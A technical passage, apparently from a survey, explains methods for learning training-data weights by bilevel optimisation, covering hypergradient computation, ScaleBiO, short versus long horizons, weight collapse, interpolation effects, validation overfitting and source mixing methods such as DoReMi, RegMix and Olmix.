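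On DataComp-small, a contest in selecting image–text pairs, the method beat the previous best entry by about as much as that entry had beaten random selection. The method also selected instruction data for Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model. Training on the selected data instead of all the data raised accuracy from 35.2% to 36.7% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and from 41.2% to 42.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. LESS, an earlier selection method, scored 35.2% on BBH and 41.8% on MMLU.

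In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation by differentiating through one segment of the run at a time, typically 5% to 10% of training. They train reward models, which score a chatbot's answers according to people's preferences. Every example starts with a weight of 1. The algorithm trains the model for one segment, computes the exact hypergradient of the validation loss at the end of that segment, updates the example weights, then moves to the next segment. At the end of the run, it resets the model but keeps the example weights, and starts again. With ten segments, each run yields ten weight updates instead of one.

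Learning weights takes several training runs before it outperforms methods that use less compute. With 77,000 human preferences and a model of half a billion parameters, it took 58.3 GPU-hours to reach a result that none of those methods matched. This comparison favors the other methods because it leaves out the compute used to search for the best share of data to keep. Learning weights also requires no final retraining, because the last weighted run already produces a model.

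### Penalty methods with two copies of the model

The ScaleBiO algorithm of Pan and colleagues uses no second derivatives at all. Write L(w, θ) for the weighted training loss. The bilevel problem requires θ to be a minimum of L, and an equivalent requirement is that no other parameters u have a lower training loss:

minimise F(θ) over w and θ, subject to L(w, θ) − min over u of L(w, u) = 0

The left side of the constraint can never be negative, since θ cannot do better than the minimum. The constraint can therefore be replaced by a penalty: multiply the left side by a large number α and add it to the objective. Subtracting the minimum over u is the same as maximising over u with a minus sign, which gives the min-max form:

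minimise over w and θ, maximise over u: F(θ) + α × [L(w, θ) − L(w, u)]

The algorithm keeps two copies of the model, θ and u, and updates them together with the weights:

- u takes a step down the weighted training loss, αL(w, u).
- θ takes a step down F(θ) + αL(w, θ), the validation loss plus α times the weighted training loss.
- Each weight wᵢ changes in proportion to −α × [lossᵢ(θ) − lossᵢ(u)].

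An example's weight increases if the copy of the model that has also trained on validation data has a lower loss on it than the copy that has not. ScaleBiO learns one weight per source, so it compares the two copies' average losses on each source. It uses a softmax function to keep the weights positive and summing to 1.

This comparison approximates the implicit formula. When θ converges, the validation gradient and the penalty gradient cancel, so αH(θ − u) ≈ −v and θ differs from u by about −H⁻¹v/α. The difference in loss on example i is then about gᵢ · (θ − u), and multiplying by α gives −gᵢ · (H⁻¹v). In the three-point example, u converges to 2.67. With α = 10, θ converges to 2.61, and the estimated hypergradients for the points at 1 and 5 are −0.99 and +1.43. The exact values are −1.11 and +1.56, and increasing α to 100 brings the estimates to −1.10 and +1.54.

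Pan and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/α if the training loss is strongly convex, but the training loss of a neural network is not. A large α also has a drawback, since their bound on the noise in the weight updates has a term that grows as α². Their convergence theorem sets α to the seventh root of the number of steps. They used α = 100 for the larger models, which would correspond to 10¹⁴ steps, so the theorem gives little assurance about the actual runs.

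Each round takes roughly three ordinary gradient calculations, two on training data and one on validation data. To save memory, ScaleBiO updates one randomly chosen block of parameters at a time in each copy of the model. This let Pan and colleagues learn source weights for a 32-billion-parameter model on eight H100 GPUs. They estimate that their experiments used about 6,000 GPU-hours in total.

Because θ takes gradient steps on the validation data, its validation loss is partly a training loss and is a poor measure of how good the weights are. Pan and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by discarding both copies and fine-tuning a fresh model on a new training set sampled according to the learned weights. For instruction following, they also added the 1,200 validation examples to the training data of the equal-weights baseline, so that it could benefit from them as ScaleBiO did.

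Results from Masiha and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 on a mix of clean and corrupted instructions, suggest that the distinction matters. ScaleBiO reached the lowest validation loss, 2.336 against 2.403 for their own method, but had a slightly higher test loss than theirs, 2.443 against 2.437. Its gap between validation and test loss was about three times that of any other method, as one would expect of a model that had trained on the validation data.

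### When the inner problem has many minima

The implicit formula requires H to be invertible, which it isn't when the lowest points of the training loss form a connected valley, because the loss is flat along the valley floor. Masiha and colleagues prove that if exactly one point in the valley has the lowest validation loss, and the training loss meets further conditions, the hypergradient exists and has the same form with a pseudoinverse in place of H⁻¹. The pseudoinverse inverts H across the valley and maps directions along it to zero. This loses nothing at the selected point, because validation loss is already as low as it can be along the floor, so v has no component in those directions.

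If two points tie for the lowest validation loss, a tiny change in the weights can change which one is selected, and the hypergradient may not exist. Masiha and colleagues construct a smooth example in which this happens infinitely often within an arbitrarily small range. Qiu and colleagues also prove convergence for inner problems with many minima, if the training loss is never nearly flat where it is well above its minimum.

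Masiha and colleagues calculate the hypergradient at the candidate model with the lowest validation loss. Their bound on the number of calculations needed for accuracy ε grows roughly as ε^−(42 + 8k), where k is the dimension of the valley. For ε = 0.1 and k = 1, the bound is about 10⁵⁰, ignoring constants. They describe it as a worst-case guarantee of existence.

In the version for large language models, each candidate takes only one training step before the selection. With four candidates and ten sources of training data, Qwen-2-7B solved 82.0% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. It solved 68.5% with one candidate and 75.7% with ScaleBiO, given the same time to learn the weights. Gemma-2-9B solved 80.9% with four candidates, 80.1% with one and 79.6% with ScaleBiO. All the methods shared a single random seed, so the large gain for Qwen may be partly luck.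 Candidates that are one step apart can also hardly have reached different parts of a valley. The experiment therefore supports selecting candidates by validation loss, but it is weak evidence for the theory of many minima.

### Whether a short horizon is enough

Short horizons take much less compute than long ones, but studies disagree on whether they work as well. Calian and colleagues tried horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps for DataRater and report that 2 worked about as well as more. Driss and colleagues found that horizons near a single step "significantly" harm performance, and suggest that this may explain some earlier negative results with learned weights.

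The two-parameter example shows how both could be right. Suppose training is at its minimum, the validation gradient stays at (1, 1), and the step length is 0.1. The update rule for sᵢ then gives these hypergradients for the same example:

| Horizon in steps | Hypergradient |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.29 |
| 2 | −0.43 |
| 4 | −0.52 |
| 8 | −0.52 |
| 64 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | +3.72 |
| Until the parameters settle | +4.40 |

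The effects computed over 2, 4 and 8 steps agree, but all three have the wrong sign for a long run because the effect in the flat direction builds up slowly. Real networks may not behave like this, but the example shows that agreement among short horizons is poor evidence about long ones.

The two groups also tested different ranges of horizons. DataRater's longest horizon was 8 steps. Driss and colleagues compared single-step horizons with horizons spanning a full run, which was 234 steps on a pool of 30,000 preferences in batches of 128. Their usual segments, a tenth or a twentieth of a run, would be about 23 or 12 steps on that pool, and over 100 steps on their largest pool at ten segments per run. Even the shorter of these segments is longer than any horizon Calian and colleagues tested.

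The comparison by Driss and colleagues isolates the effect of the horizon fairly well, because the two settings differed mainly in how much later training each update took into account. A single-step hypergradient is zero for every example outside the current batch, and each example appears in one batch per run, so each weight gets one update per run with either horizon. Both settings also used 15 runs, the same optimiser and the same step size.

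DataRater may be more tolerant of errors in the hypergradients of individual examples. Its weights come from a shared function, so these errors can average out over many examples and eight inner models. When each example has its own weight, as in the comparison by Driss and colleagues, the errors don't average out across examples. DataRater also ends by dropping low-rated examples, so it needs only a roughly correct ranking rather than accurate weights.

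The validation data may also matter. DataRater's training and validation data matched, so its main task was to find text that teaches little, such as garbled characters. Such text is probably unhelpful at almost any stage of training, so one or two steps may be enough to reveal it. Driss and colleagues tuned weights on general chatbot preferences for a validation set of science, mathematics and coding questions. Unlike garbled text, an ordinary preference about a holiday itinerary may affect a model that judges mathematics differently depending on what else the model learns.

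Neither group varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most. Masiha and colleagues' result fits the idea that averaging helps, since they learned only ten source weights from single-step candidates and still improved on equal weights. ScaleBiO partly avoids the problem because its two copies carry over from one weight update to the next, which gives slow effects time to build up in the difference between them. However, the weight updates lag until the copies catch up.

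On this evidence, two steps are reasonable when a shared function filters general web text. Long segments are safer when each example has its own weight and the validation set comes from another domain. A developer who is unsure could compute the hypergradients through one full run of a small model and check how often their signs match those from a short horizon.

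## When learned weights collapse, have no effect or overfit

An accurate hypergradient does not guarantee useful weights. The algorithm may put almost all the weight on a few examples. If the model fits its training data exactly, the weights may have no effect on the final model. Weights tuned on a small validation set may also overfit to noise in that set. These failures have different causes, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

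### Collapse onto a few examples

In principle, each update of the data weights needs a fully trained model. That takes too much compute, so most algorithms use a warm start, in which they alternate between training the model for one step and updating the data weights, without restarting either. Ivanova and Ablin show that this shortcut can drive nearly all the data weights to zero.

In the three-point example, suppose the model learns so slowly that θ stays at 2.67 while the weights change. The hypergradients for the points at 1, 2 and 5 then stay at −1.11, −0.44 and +1.56. With a step size of 0.1, mirror descent reaches the good weights of (0.48, 0.36, 0.16) after about four updates, but it continues past them because the hypergradients haven't changed. After 100 updates, the point at 1 has nearly 800 times the weight of the point at 2, and the point at 5 has practically none. When θ does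 move, it therefore moves towards 1 instead of 2. Once θ falls below 2, the hypergradients for the points at 1 and 5 change sign, and weight starts to shift to the point at 5.

Ivanova and Ablin prove a more general result for a model whose p parameters stay fixed while the weights change. The weights can stop changing only when every example with a positive weight has the same hypergradient, since otherwise weight would keep moving between examples. The implicit formula gives example i the hypergradient −gᵢ · z, where z = H⁻¹v is the same list of p numbers for every example. Making the hypergradients of k examples equal puts k conditions on those p numbers, which can all be met only when k is at most p, unless the gradients have special structure. So if the weights settle, at most p of them are above zero. Whether they always settle is unproven, and some simulated runs seemed to oscillate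 indefinitely.

This limit has no effect when a developer fine-tunes a language model with billions of parameters on a million examples. The winner-takes-all behaviour in the three-point example is more worrying because it can happen however many parameters the model has. If every example's loss has the same second derivatives, z does not depend on the weights, and the example with the lowest hypergradient ends up with all the weight. The same happens if an algorithm adds up one-step hypergradients while the model's parameters stay fixed. In a simulation with five examples and three parameters, most runs from random starts ended with one positive weight, although the limit allows three.

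Ivanova and Ablin also ran a test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They gave 90% of 8,000 training images a wrong label, which left about 800 correct ones, and tuned one weight per image on correctly labelled data. The model was linear, with about 7,840 parameters (784 pixels times ten digits). They ran SOBA, a warm-start method, for 12,000 steps at different ratios between the step sizes for the weights and the model.

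At the lowest ratios, the weights had barely moved by the end and accuracy was around 10%, no better than guessing. At ratios from 0.1 to 100, the weights picked out the correct images, and accuracy came close to that of a model trained on those images alone. At much higher ratios, the weights became extremely sparse and accuracy fell, until a single image held all the weight at the highest ratios. The limit of p cannot explain this collapse, because it would have allowed thousands of positive weights. Even with all the weight on one image, accuracy was far higher than training on one image alone could produce, because the model had learnt from the other images before their weights vanished.

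The working ratios spanned a thousandfold range, but training at the low end took about 1,000 times as long as at the high end. When Ivanova and Ablin fixed the model's step size and varied only the other step size, very few settings gave good results quickly.

They recommend updating the weights more slowly. The more slowly the weights change relative to the model, the closer their path gets to that of the exact algorithm, which trains the model fully before each update. Slower updates make training take longer, and a developer can't know the right speed in advance.

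Saving the data weights during training is a precaution that takes less compute. Ivanova and Ablin ran a regression test with two clusters of points, only one of which matched the validation data. The weights were concentrated on the matching cluster between steps 1,000 and 5,000, then collapsed. A model trained to completion with the weights from that period was accurate, whereas the model trained alongside the weights caught up only after the collapse. A developer who tracks the effective sample size could stop when it begins to drop steeply and retrain with the weights saved before the drop.

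An entropy penalty counters collapse directly by adding τ × (w₁ log w₁ + … + wₙ log wₙ) to the validation loss. This term is lowest when all the weights are equal. With fixed hypergradients, the weights then settle in proportion to exp(−hypergradient/τ) instead of all but one falling to zero. In the three-point example with θ at 2.67 and τ = 1, the weights are about (0.63, 0.32, 0.04), which gives an effective sample size of 2. But τ is one more setting to choose. If it is too small, the weights still collapse, and if it is too large, they stay nearly equal even when some of the data is bad.

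The weights collapse partly because they must sum to 1, so raising one means lowering others. Ivanova and Ablin replaced mirror descent with sigmoid functions scaled to sum to 1, and the weights still collapsed. If each weight could instead vary independently between 0 and 1, fixed hypergradients would push the weight of every helpful example to 1 and that of every harmful one to 0, so many examples could keep a nonzero weight.

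Longer horizons help too, because the hypergradient then includes more of the model's response to the weights. Driss and colleagues update the weights once per segment, which also gives the model time to respond before the next update.

### When a perfect fit cancels the weights

Since weights work by determining where a model's errors fall, they may make no difference to a model that can fit every example exactly.

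Suppose a model has one parameter, θ₀, shared by all examples, and an extra parameter for each of two training examples, θ₁ and θ₂. Its outputs for the training examples are θ₀ + θ₁ and θ₀ + θ₂, and their targets are 1 and 5. Its output for any new example is θ₀. All parameters start at zero, and the loss is half the squared error.

Since θ₀ contributes to both outputs, each training step changes it by the sum of the changes to θ₁ and θ₂, so θ₀ = θ₁ + θ₂ throughout. The only values that satisfy this and fit both examples are θ₀ = 2, θ₁ = −1 and θ₂ = 3. Training reaches these values with weights of (0.9, 0.1) and with equal weights, so the model predicts 2 for a new example in both cases.

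The weights do affect predictions during training. After one step of length 0.1, the prediction for a new example is 0.14 with weights of (0.9, 0.1) and 0.30 with equal weights. A weight of exactly zero changes the final result too. Dropping the second example gives θ₀ = θ₁ = 0.5, so the prediction is 0.5. If that example instead has a weight of 0.001, the final prediction is 2 again, but training takes a few hundred times as many steps as with equal weights.

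*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves this for linear models with more parameters than examples. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) With squared loss, each step moves the parameters along a combination of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination from a given starting point fits every example, so any training that reaches a perfect fit ends at the same parameters. This holds even if the weights change during training, as long as each settles at a value above zero. The paper extends the result to very wide neural networks trained with small steps for a very long time.

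Classifiers usually train on a logarithmic loss that never reaches zero, but the weights lose their effect there too. If a model classifies an example correctly with a large margin M, the loss is roughly exp(−M). Multiplying that by 256 gives about exp(−(M − 5.5)), so a weight of 256 has the same effect as reducing the margin by 5.5. Margins keep growing during training, so this fixed reduction matters less and less. For linear classifiers, Zhai and colleagues prove that the boundary between the classes approaches the one with the widest margin, whatever the weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops a related theory for deep networks and extends it to weights that the algorithm adjusts during training.

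The theory followed an experimental finding. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs, with weights favouring one class or the other by up to 256 to 1. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images that a network classified as dogs had no clear relation to them.

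On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random seed. Byrd and Lipton first took a majority vote over nine seeds for each weighting, which removes some noise and so slightly raises the first figure. Even so, extreme differences in weight mattered about as little as a new seed. Mislabeling 5% of the images did not restore the effect of weighting, because the network could fit the wrong labels too.

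Language-model pretraining is far from these conditions, because a model that sees most passages only once stops well short of a perfect fit. Byrd and Lipton provide some indirect evidence from fine-tuning BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. Under the more extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 passes through the training data to stabilise, whereas developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four.

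Weights should therefore have an effect in a single pass over the data, although one classification task with a small model is weak evidence for pretraining at scale. The interpolation result is a more serious concern when a developer fine-tunes a large model for many passes on a small dataset. It may also matter when a long training run repeats a small, high-quality source many times.

The obvious way to preserve the effect of the weights is to stop training early. Another is L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, which restored some of the effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Zhai and colleagues prove that for wide networks with squared loss, the penalty preserves the effect only if it is strong enough to worsen the fit noticeably. If the training loss still falls below ε, the predictions differ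 from those of ordinary training by at most order √ε. Byrd and Lipton object that using L2 regularisation makes the effect of the weights depend on the strength of a penalty that has no obvious connection to them.

Dropping examples outright avoids the problem, and in Byrd and Lipton's tests, removing part of one class did change the predictions. Masiha and colleagues instead use validation loss to choose among well-fitting models.

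### How learned weights separate correct labels from wrong ones

The result of Zhai and colleagues need not hold if learned weights reach zero. In *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025) work out when this happens for training data with some wrong labels and a small, correctly labelled validation set. They analyse a one-step method like that of Ren and colleagues, except that the weights carry over from step to step and can take any value between 0 and 1.

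For two classes labelled +1 and −1, the weight of training example i changes in proportion to

errorᵢ × [similarity(i, 1) × error₁ + … + similarity(i, m) × errorₘ]

An error is the network's output minus the label, and the sum in brackets runs over the m validation examples. The similarity of two examples measures how far a training step on one would move the output for the other. The outputs start at zero, so each error is at first the negative of the label. A wrong label therefore lowers the weight of an example that resembles the validation data, as in the method of Ren and colleagues.

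Zhang and colleagues prove that training then goes through three phases:

1. The weights of correctly labelled examples rise to 1, and those of mislabelled examples fall to 0.
2. The weights stay there while the model learns from the correct examples and its errors on the validation set shrink.
3. The validation errors become so small that approximation errors outweigh the sum in brackets. Mislabelled examples can then regain weight.

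The proof assumes a very wide network and squared loss. It also assumes that similarity is positive within a class and negative between classes, though Zhang and colleagues relax this condition somewhat. The model's step size must be small, and the step size for the data weights must grow as the model's step size shrinks. Fast updates to the data weights caused collapse in Ivanova and Ablin's experiments, but they help here because the weights do not have to sum to a fixed total.

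In a test on two MNIST digits, the weights went through all three phases, and those of mislabelled images drifted only slightly from zero at the end. Meta-Weight-Net, an earlier method that learns a function from an example's loss to its weight, deteriorated much more. Zhang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with half of the labels wrong, where ordinary training reached 78.2% accuracy. Meta-Weight-Net's accuracy was 85.6% at its best epoch (one pass through the data), about seven percentage points higher than ordinary training, but fell to 74.5% by the last epoch, about four points lower.

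Zhang and colleagues replace the errors in the formula with a check of whether two examples have the same label, and measure similarity by the network's internal features. This signal does not vanish as the validation errors shrink, and the method reached 87.0% on the same test. However, the method no longer uses validation loss, and matching labels has no direct equivalent for free text. The third phase may be less of a danger for language models because their errors on validation text remain sizeable, but those errors can still cancel when averaged.

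Harder validation examples may keep the signal useful for longer. In *Improving Generalization via Meta-Learning on Hard Samples*, Jain, Suggala and Shenoy (2024) trained an ordinary image classifier and ranked the examples by how clearly it preferred the right label. They then learned weights using the easiest, hardest or randomly chosen examples as the validation set. Across their datasets, test accuracy was lowest with the easy set and highest with the hard one.

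Jain and colleagues' full method, which learns the split and the weights together, improved ImageNet accuracy by about 1%. They suggest the gains come from wider margins on test images, so the link to a fading signal is only a possibility. Although the hardest examples in a noisy dataset may also be the mislabelled ones, the method beat ordinary training by 4.2% on Clothing1M, a collection of product photographs with many wrong labels.

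### Overfitting the validation set

When a search picks the weights with the lowest validation loss, that loss is partly luck. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization*, bound the expected gap between it and the loss on new data. If losses lie between 0 and 1, and the search picks the best of T fixed candidates using m validation examples, the gap is at most

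√(log T / 2m)

A version that holds with a stated probability, and not just on average, adds a term for the confidence level.

With 500 validation examples, a developer who tries 11 mixing ratios, such as a mathematics share of 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%, has T = 11, so the logarithm is 2.4 and the bound is about 0.05. A developer who decides separately whether to keep or drop each of 1,000 training examples has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, so the logarithm is 693 and the bound is 0.83, which is almost no guarantee for a loss that can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.05 would take about 139,000 validation examples.

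The figure of 0.83 is pessimistic for a gradient search because it allows for an algorithm that finds the luckiest subset. A gradient search starts from equal weights and takes a limited number of steps, and each validation example has only a small influence on its direction. Many subsets also produce nearly the same model, so their validation scores are similar and there are fewer chances for a subset to stand out by luck.

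Bao and colleagues derive a separate bound from this limited influence. If replacing one validation example changes the final model's expected loss on any new example by at most β, then the expected gap between validation loss and loss on new data is also at most β. For gradient search, β shrinks as 1/m, faster than the 1/√m of the selection bound, and does not depend directly on the number of weights. It grows with the number of weight updates, but less than proportionally.

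The horizon K, the number of training steps behind each hypergradient, is a bigger problem. In the worst case, β grows roughly as (1 + ηγ)^(2K), where η is the step length and γ is an upper limit on the curvature of the training loss. With ηγ = 0.1 and K = 100, that factor is about 200 million, so the bound is too loose to be useful. β grows only as K² if the training loss is convex, and stops growing with K if it is strongly convex, but the training loss of a neural network is neither.

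Bao and colleagues also observed the overfitting directly. They took 2,000 MNIST images for training and 200 for validation, gave about half of the training images wrong labels, and learned one weight per training image. With long horizons and many weight updates, validation loss kept falling while test loss rose. With short horizons and few updates, the weights did not fit the validation set.

Random search over the weights showed no overfitting, but its validation loss was clearly higher than gradient search's, because random guesses rarely find good values for 2,000 weights at once. When Bao and colleagues tuned fewer quantities, the two methods reached similar validation losses, but gradient search overfitted more and had the worse test loss. This favours training on several candidate mixtures and comparing them when there are only a few mixing ratios to tune.

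In these experiments the model restarted from the same point before every weight update. *On Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Optimization Problem* (2022) extends the theory to warm starts, where the model and the weights both continue from their previous values. Its experiments likewise suggest that a poorly chosen number of steps easily leads to underfitting or overfitting.

Zhou, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization*, trace the problem to error in the hypergradient. They divide this error into bias, which comes from approximations such as stopping the inner training early, and variance, which comes from the particular examples in the training and validation sets. More training steps reduce the bias, but their bound on the variance falls only as the two sets grow. An algorithm that always uses the same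 validation set is therefore influenced by the same chance features of that set at every update.

Their remedy is to average the hypergradients over five or ten different splits of the data into training and validation sets. The bound on the variance is inversely proportional to the number of splits. The proof assumes the splits are independent, but they share much of their data, so the real improvement is probably smaller. Re-splitting also assumes that both sets come from the same distribution. A developer who tunes weights for web text on a validation set of mathematics problems cannot shuffle the two together and would have to resample within the validation set.

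Bao and colleagues tried weight decay, a penalty that pulls values towards zero, on the model's parameters and on the numbers that determine the example weights. Applied to those numbers, it pulls the example weights towards equality, much like an entropy penalty. Either penalty usually reduced overfitting, but using both was in most cases slightly worse than using the better one alone, and too strong a penalty could make training unstable.

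These results may not count against the long horizons that Driss and colleagues found necessary, because the scales differ greatly. Bao and colleagues tested weight decay with a horizon of 512 steps, which at 100 images per step is about 26 passes through their training set. Driss and colleagues usually look ahead by a tenth of a pass or less, though they repeat the whole run several times, which gives the weights more opportunities to overfit. A third held-out set, used only to decide when to stop updating the weights, would show when overfitting begins.

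## One weight per source, per topic or per example

For a million documents from ten sources, a search guided by validation loss can tune ten weights, one per source, or a million, one per document. Tuning more weights can improve the trained model further, but it also makes it easier to fit noise in the validation set. The table lists the main schemes from coarse to fine, with the number of values each requires for this dataset.

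| Scheme | Values to choose | Examples that must share a weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop each source | 10 yes-or-no choices | All examples from the kept sources |
| Mixing ratio, set by hand or learned | 9 | Examples from the same source |
| Groups by topic and format, 24 of each | 46 | Examples with the same topic and format |
| Weighting function | About 300 (Meta-Weight-Net) to 50 million (DataRater) | Examples with the same features |
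| Free weight per example | 999,999 | None |

The weights sum to 1, so ten sources need only nine values. The count for topics and formats assumes that the algorithm learns a separate set of weights for each and multiplies the two sets. DataRater's weighting function has more parameters than there are documents here, but it tends to give similar texts similar weights, so it can vary the weights less freely than its parameter count suggests.

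### Why free weights can match any coarser scheme

Free weights can reproduce every other scheme in the table. A mixing ratio is the case of equal weights within each source, and a source filter gives the dropped sources a weight of zero. Storing a weighting function's output for each example reproduces that function, as long as the outputs stay fixed during training. Because free weights allow every weighting that the coarser schemes allow, and many more, their lowest possible validation loss cannot be higher than that of the coarser schemes.

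A topic can span several sources and a source can cover several topics, so topic weights cannot reproduce source weights, or the reverse. Weighting by topic gives a physics paper from a preprint archive and a physics blog post the same weight, while weighting by source gives the blog post the same weight as every other web page. A separate weight for each combination of source and topic can reproduce both schemes.

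The guarantee applies only to validation loss. In the three-point example, suppose that the points at 1 and 2 come from source A and the point at 5 from source B. The true target is still 2, but the single validation value happens to be 1. With one weight per source, the estimate can lie anywhere from 1.5, the average of A, to 5. The best choice is 1.5, with a validation loss of 0.125. With free weights, all the weight can go on the point at 1, which brings validation loss to zero. But if the next held-out value is 2, the free weights have a loss of 0.5 and the source weights have a loss of 0.125, because sharing a weight kept the estimate from moving all the way to 1.

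This protection weakens as the number of groups grows. With 500 validation examples, the worst-case selection bound of Bao and colleagues is 0.08 when each of ten sources is either kept or dropped. If each group can instead have one of 11 weights, the bound is about 0.15 for ten sources, 0.24 for 24 topics and 0.83 for 288 groups.

### An example with two sources

Suppose sources A and B supply 1,000 examples each, and 70% of A's examples and 40% of B's are useful. Keeping both sources gives 1,100 useful examples out of 2,000, or 55%. Dropping B raises the useful share to 70% but leaves only 700 useful examples.

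Suppose a scorer judges each example separately and is right 80% of the time, whatever the source and whether or not the example is useful. It keeps 880 of the 1,100 useful examples and wrongly keeps 180 of the 900 useless ones. The purity of the kept set is 880/1,060, or 83%, so the scorer keeps more useful examples than the source filter does, at higher purity. A scorer that is right 60% of the time keeps 660 useful examples and 360 useless ones, for a purity of 65%. Dropping B would then keep more useful examples and give higher purity.

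The two methods have equal purity when the scorer's accuracy a satisfies

1,100a / [1,100a + 900(1 − a)] = 0.7

which gives a ≈ 0.656, or about 66%. To keep as many useful examples as the source filter, the scorer needs an accuracy of only 700/1,100, or about 64%.

The required accuracy depends on how different the sources are. Each row of the next table divides the same 1,100 useful examples differently between A and B. The third column gives the share of the variance in usefulness that comes from the difference between the two source averages.

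| Useful in A and in B | Purity after dropping B | Variance between sources | Accuracy needed to match that purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 55% | 55% | 0% | 50% |
| 70% and 40% | 70% | 9% | 66% |
| 95% and 15% | 95% | 65% | 94% |

The scorer with 80% accuracy reaches 83% purity in every row. That is a large improvement in the first row, where the source carries no information, but it is much worse than dropping B in the last row. The gain from judging examples individually depends on how much usefulness varies within sources and how well the scorer detects it.

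A developer can also use both the source and the score. In the 70–40 case with the 80% scorer, an example from B that passes is useful 73% of the time, and one from A that fails is useful 37% of the time, so the score should count for more than the source. With the 60% scorer, the source should count for more, because an example from A that fails is useful 61% of the time and one from B that passes 50%. A weighting function that takes both the source and the text as inputs could learn how much each should count.

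In the example, the scorer's errors are spread evenly, but a real scorer may reject nearly everything written in a dialect or an unusual format. Its average accuracy would not show this.

### Mixing ratios set by hand

Many developers set their ratios with a simple rule. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) surveys these rules. The simplest are to sample every source equally or in proportion to its size. Temperature sampling can produce ratios between these two. It raises each source's natural share to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. For the earlier collection of 900 web pages and 100 mathematics problems, T = 1 keeps the natural 90:10, T = 2 gives 75:25, and a very large T approaches 50:50.

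Temperature sampling is common in multilingual models, where it gives languages with little text a larger share. Published temperatures range from 1.43 for mBERT to 3.33 for XLM-R and mT5, and mmBERT's developers raise the temperature in stages from 1.43 to 3.33 during training. Because a single number sets all the weights, sources of the same size always get the same weight. Temperature sampling may also repeat a small source too often. UniMax, another rule in the survey, spreads training evenly across sources but limits how many times each can be repeated.

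The survey concludes that these rules usually give suboptimal mixes but remain the first choice in many projects because they need almost no compute and behave predictably. A learned ratio has to outperform them by enough to justify the search.

### Learning one weight per source

An early method for learning the ratios was DoReMi, which needs two small models:

1. Train a reference model on the default mix.
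2. Train a proxy model of the same size, and raise the weight of each source where the proxy's loss most exceeds the reference model's.
3. Average the weights over the proxy's training run, and use them to train the large model.

The excess loss is the gap between the two losses. Stanford CRFM's *DoReMi* (2023) explains that a high value means the proxy has room to improve, because the reference model reached a lower loss on the same text. A low value means the proxy has already learnt the source or the text is too noisy to learn. Plain worst-case weighting would give garbled text more weight because its loss stays high, and subtracting the reference loss addresses this.

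DoReMi used models of 280 million parameters to learn weights for The Pile, a collection of text from many sources. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with those weights was on average 6.5 percentage points more accurate on downstream tasks than one trained with the default weights. Liang and colleagues later found that DoReMi also improved on the default proportions of another corpus, SlimPajama, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 6 billion and on 30 billion tokens. But DoReMi does not tune its weights on a validation set from a chosen target, so a developer who wants a mathematics model cannot use it to favour mathematics.

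In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) instead use regression to choose the ratios. They train several hundred tiny models on random mixes and fit a regression that predicts a model's loss from its mix. They then use the regression to score many simulated mixes, which takes very little compute, and train the large model on the average of the best ones. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) points out that this matches a classical statistical design for studying blends, in which the sources are the ingredients, each small training run is one trial, and the fitted regression describes how the result depends on the proportions.

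RegMix approaches the bilevel problem without a hypergradient, using a regression to predict validation loss from the weights. It needs many training runs, and the number rises with the number of weights. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) measured this increase in *Olmix*, while developing the data mix for the open model Olmo 3. They tested a regression on 6, 12, 18 and 24 groups of data, modelling loss as a constant plus the exponential of a weighted sum of the groups' shares. The error depended on the number of runs per group, and they recommend at least 3(m + 1) runs for m groups. That is 75 runs for 24 groups and about three million for a million free weights, so the approach is limited to coarse schemes.

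The small models also have to rank mixes in the same order as the large one. Chen, Murray and colleagues compared small models with billion-parameter models trained on the same mixes. The rank correlation was only 0.73 for models with 1 million parameters but about 0.9 for those with 15 million or more. Liu, Zheng and colleagues had reported success with 1-million-parameter models, but their public code builds models with closer to 15 million parameters.

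Even with a few dozen weights, a search can choose a poor mix because of errors in its predictions. In the Olmix tests, the mix with the lowest predicted loss was not the best one for billion-parameter models. Adding a penalty for departing from the natural proportions made the predicted loss worse but the actual results better. Allowing more repetition also shifted weight steadily towards the most useful groups, such as software development. If code makes up 5% of the available text and 40% of the learned mix, a run as long as the whole dataset goes through the code eight times, so the best ratio depends on the length of the run.

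Datasets also change while a model is in development. Chen, Murray and colleagues simulated five rounds of adding, removing, splitting and revising data, ending with 64 groups. After each round, they kept the relative weights of the unaffected groups fixed and relearned the rest. This improved performance by 11.6% over natural proportions, 95% of the gain from relearning every weight, with 74% fewer small runs. *Decouple Searching from Training* also reduces the number of runs, by training one model on each candidate dataset and then merging the models in different proportions to predict how a mix would perform. It still describes finding the best mix as an open challenge.

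### What ScaleBiO's source weights achieved

ScaleBiO, the penalty method with two copies of the model, learns source weights directly from validation loss. Pan and colleagues first tested it on cases with a known solution. In one, they trained GPT-2 on a source of 1,000 clean instruction examples and a source of 9,000 examples whose answers they had replaced with a full stop. ScaleBiO gave the corrupted source very little weight. One weight per source was enough because all the corrupted examples were in the same source. If both sources had contained the same proportion of corrupted examples, no choice of source weights could have reduced their influence.

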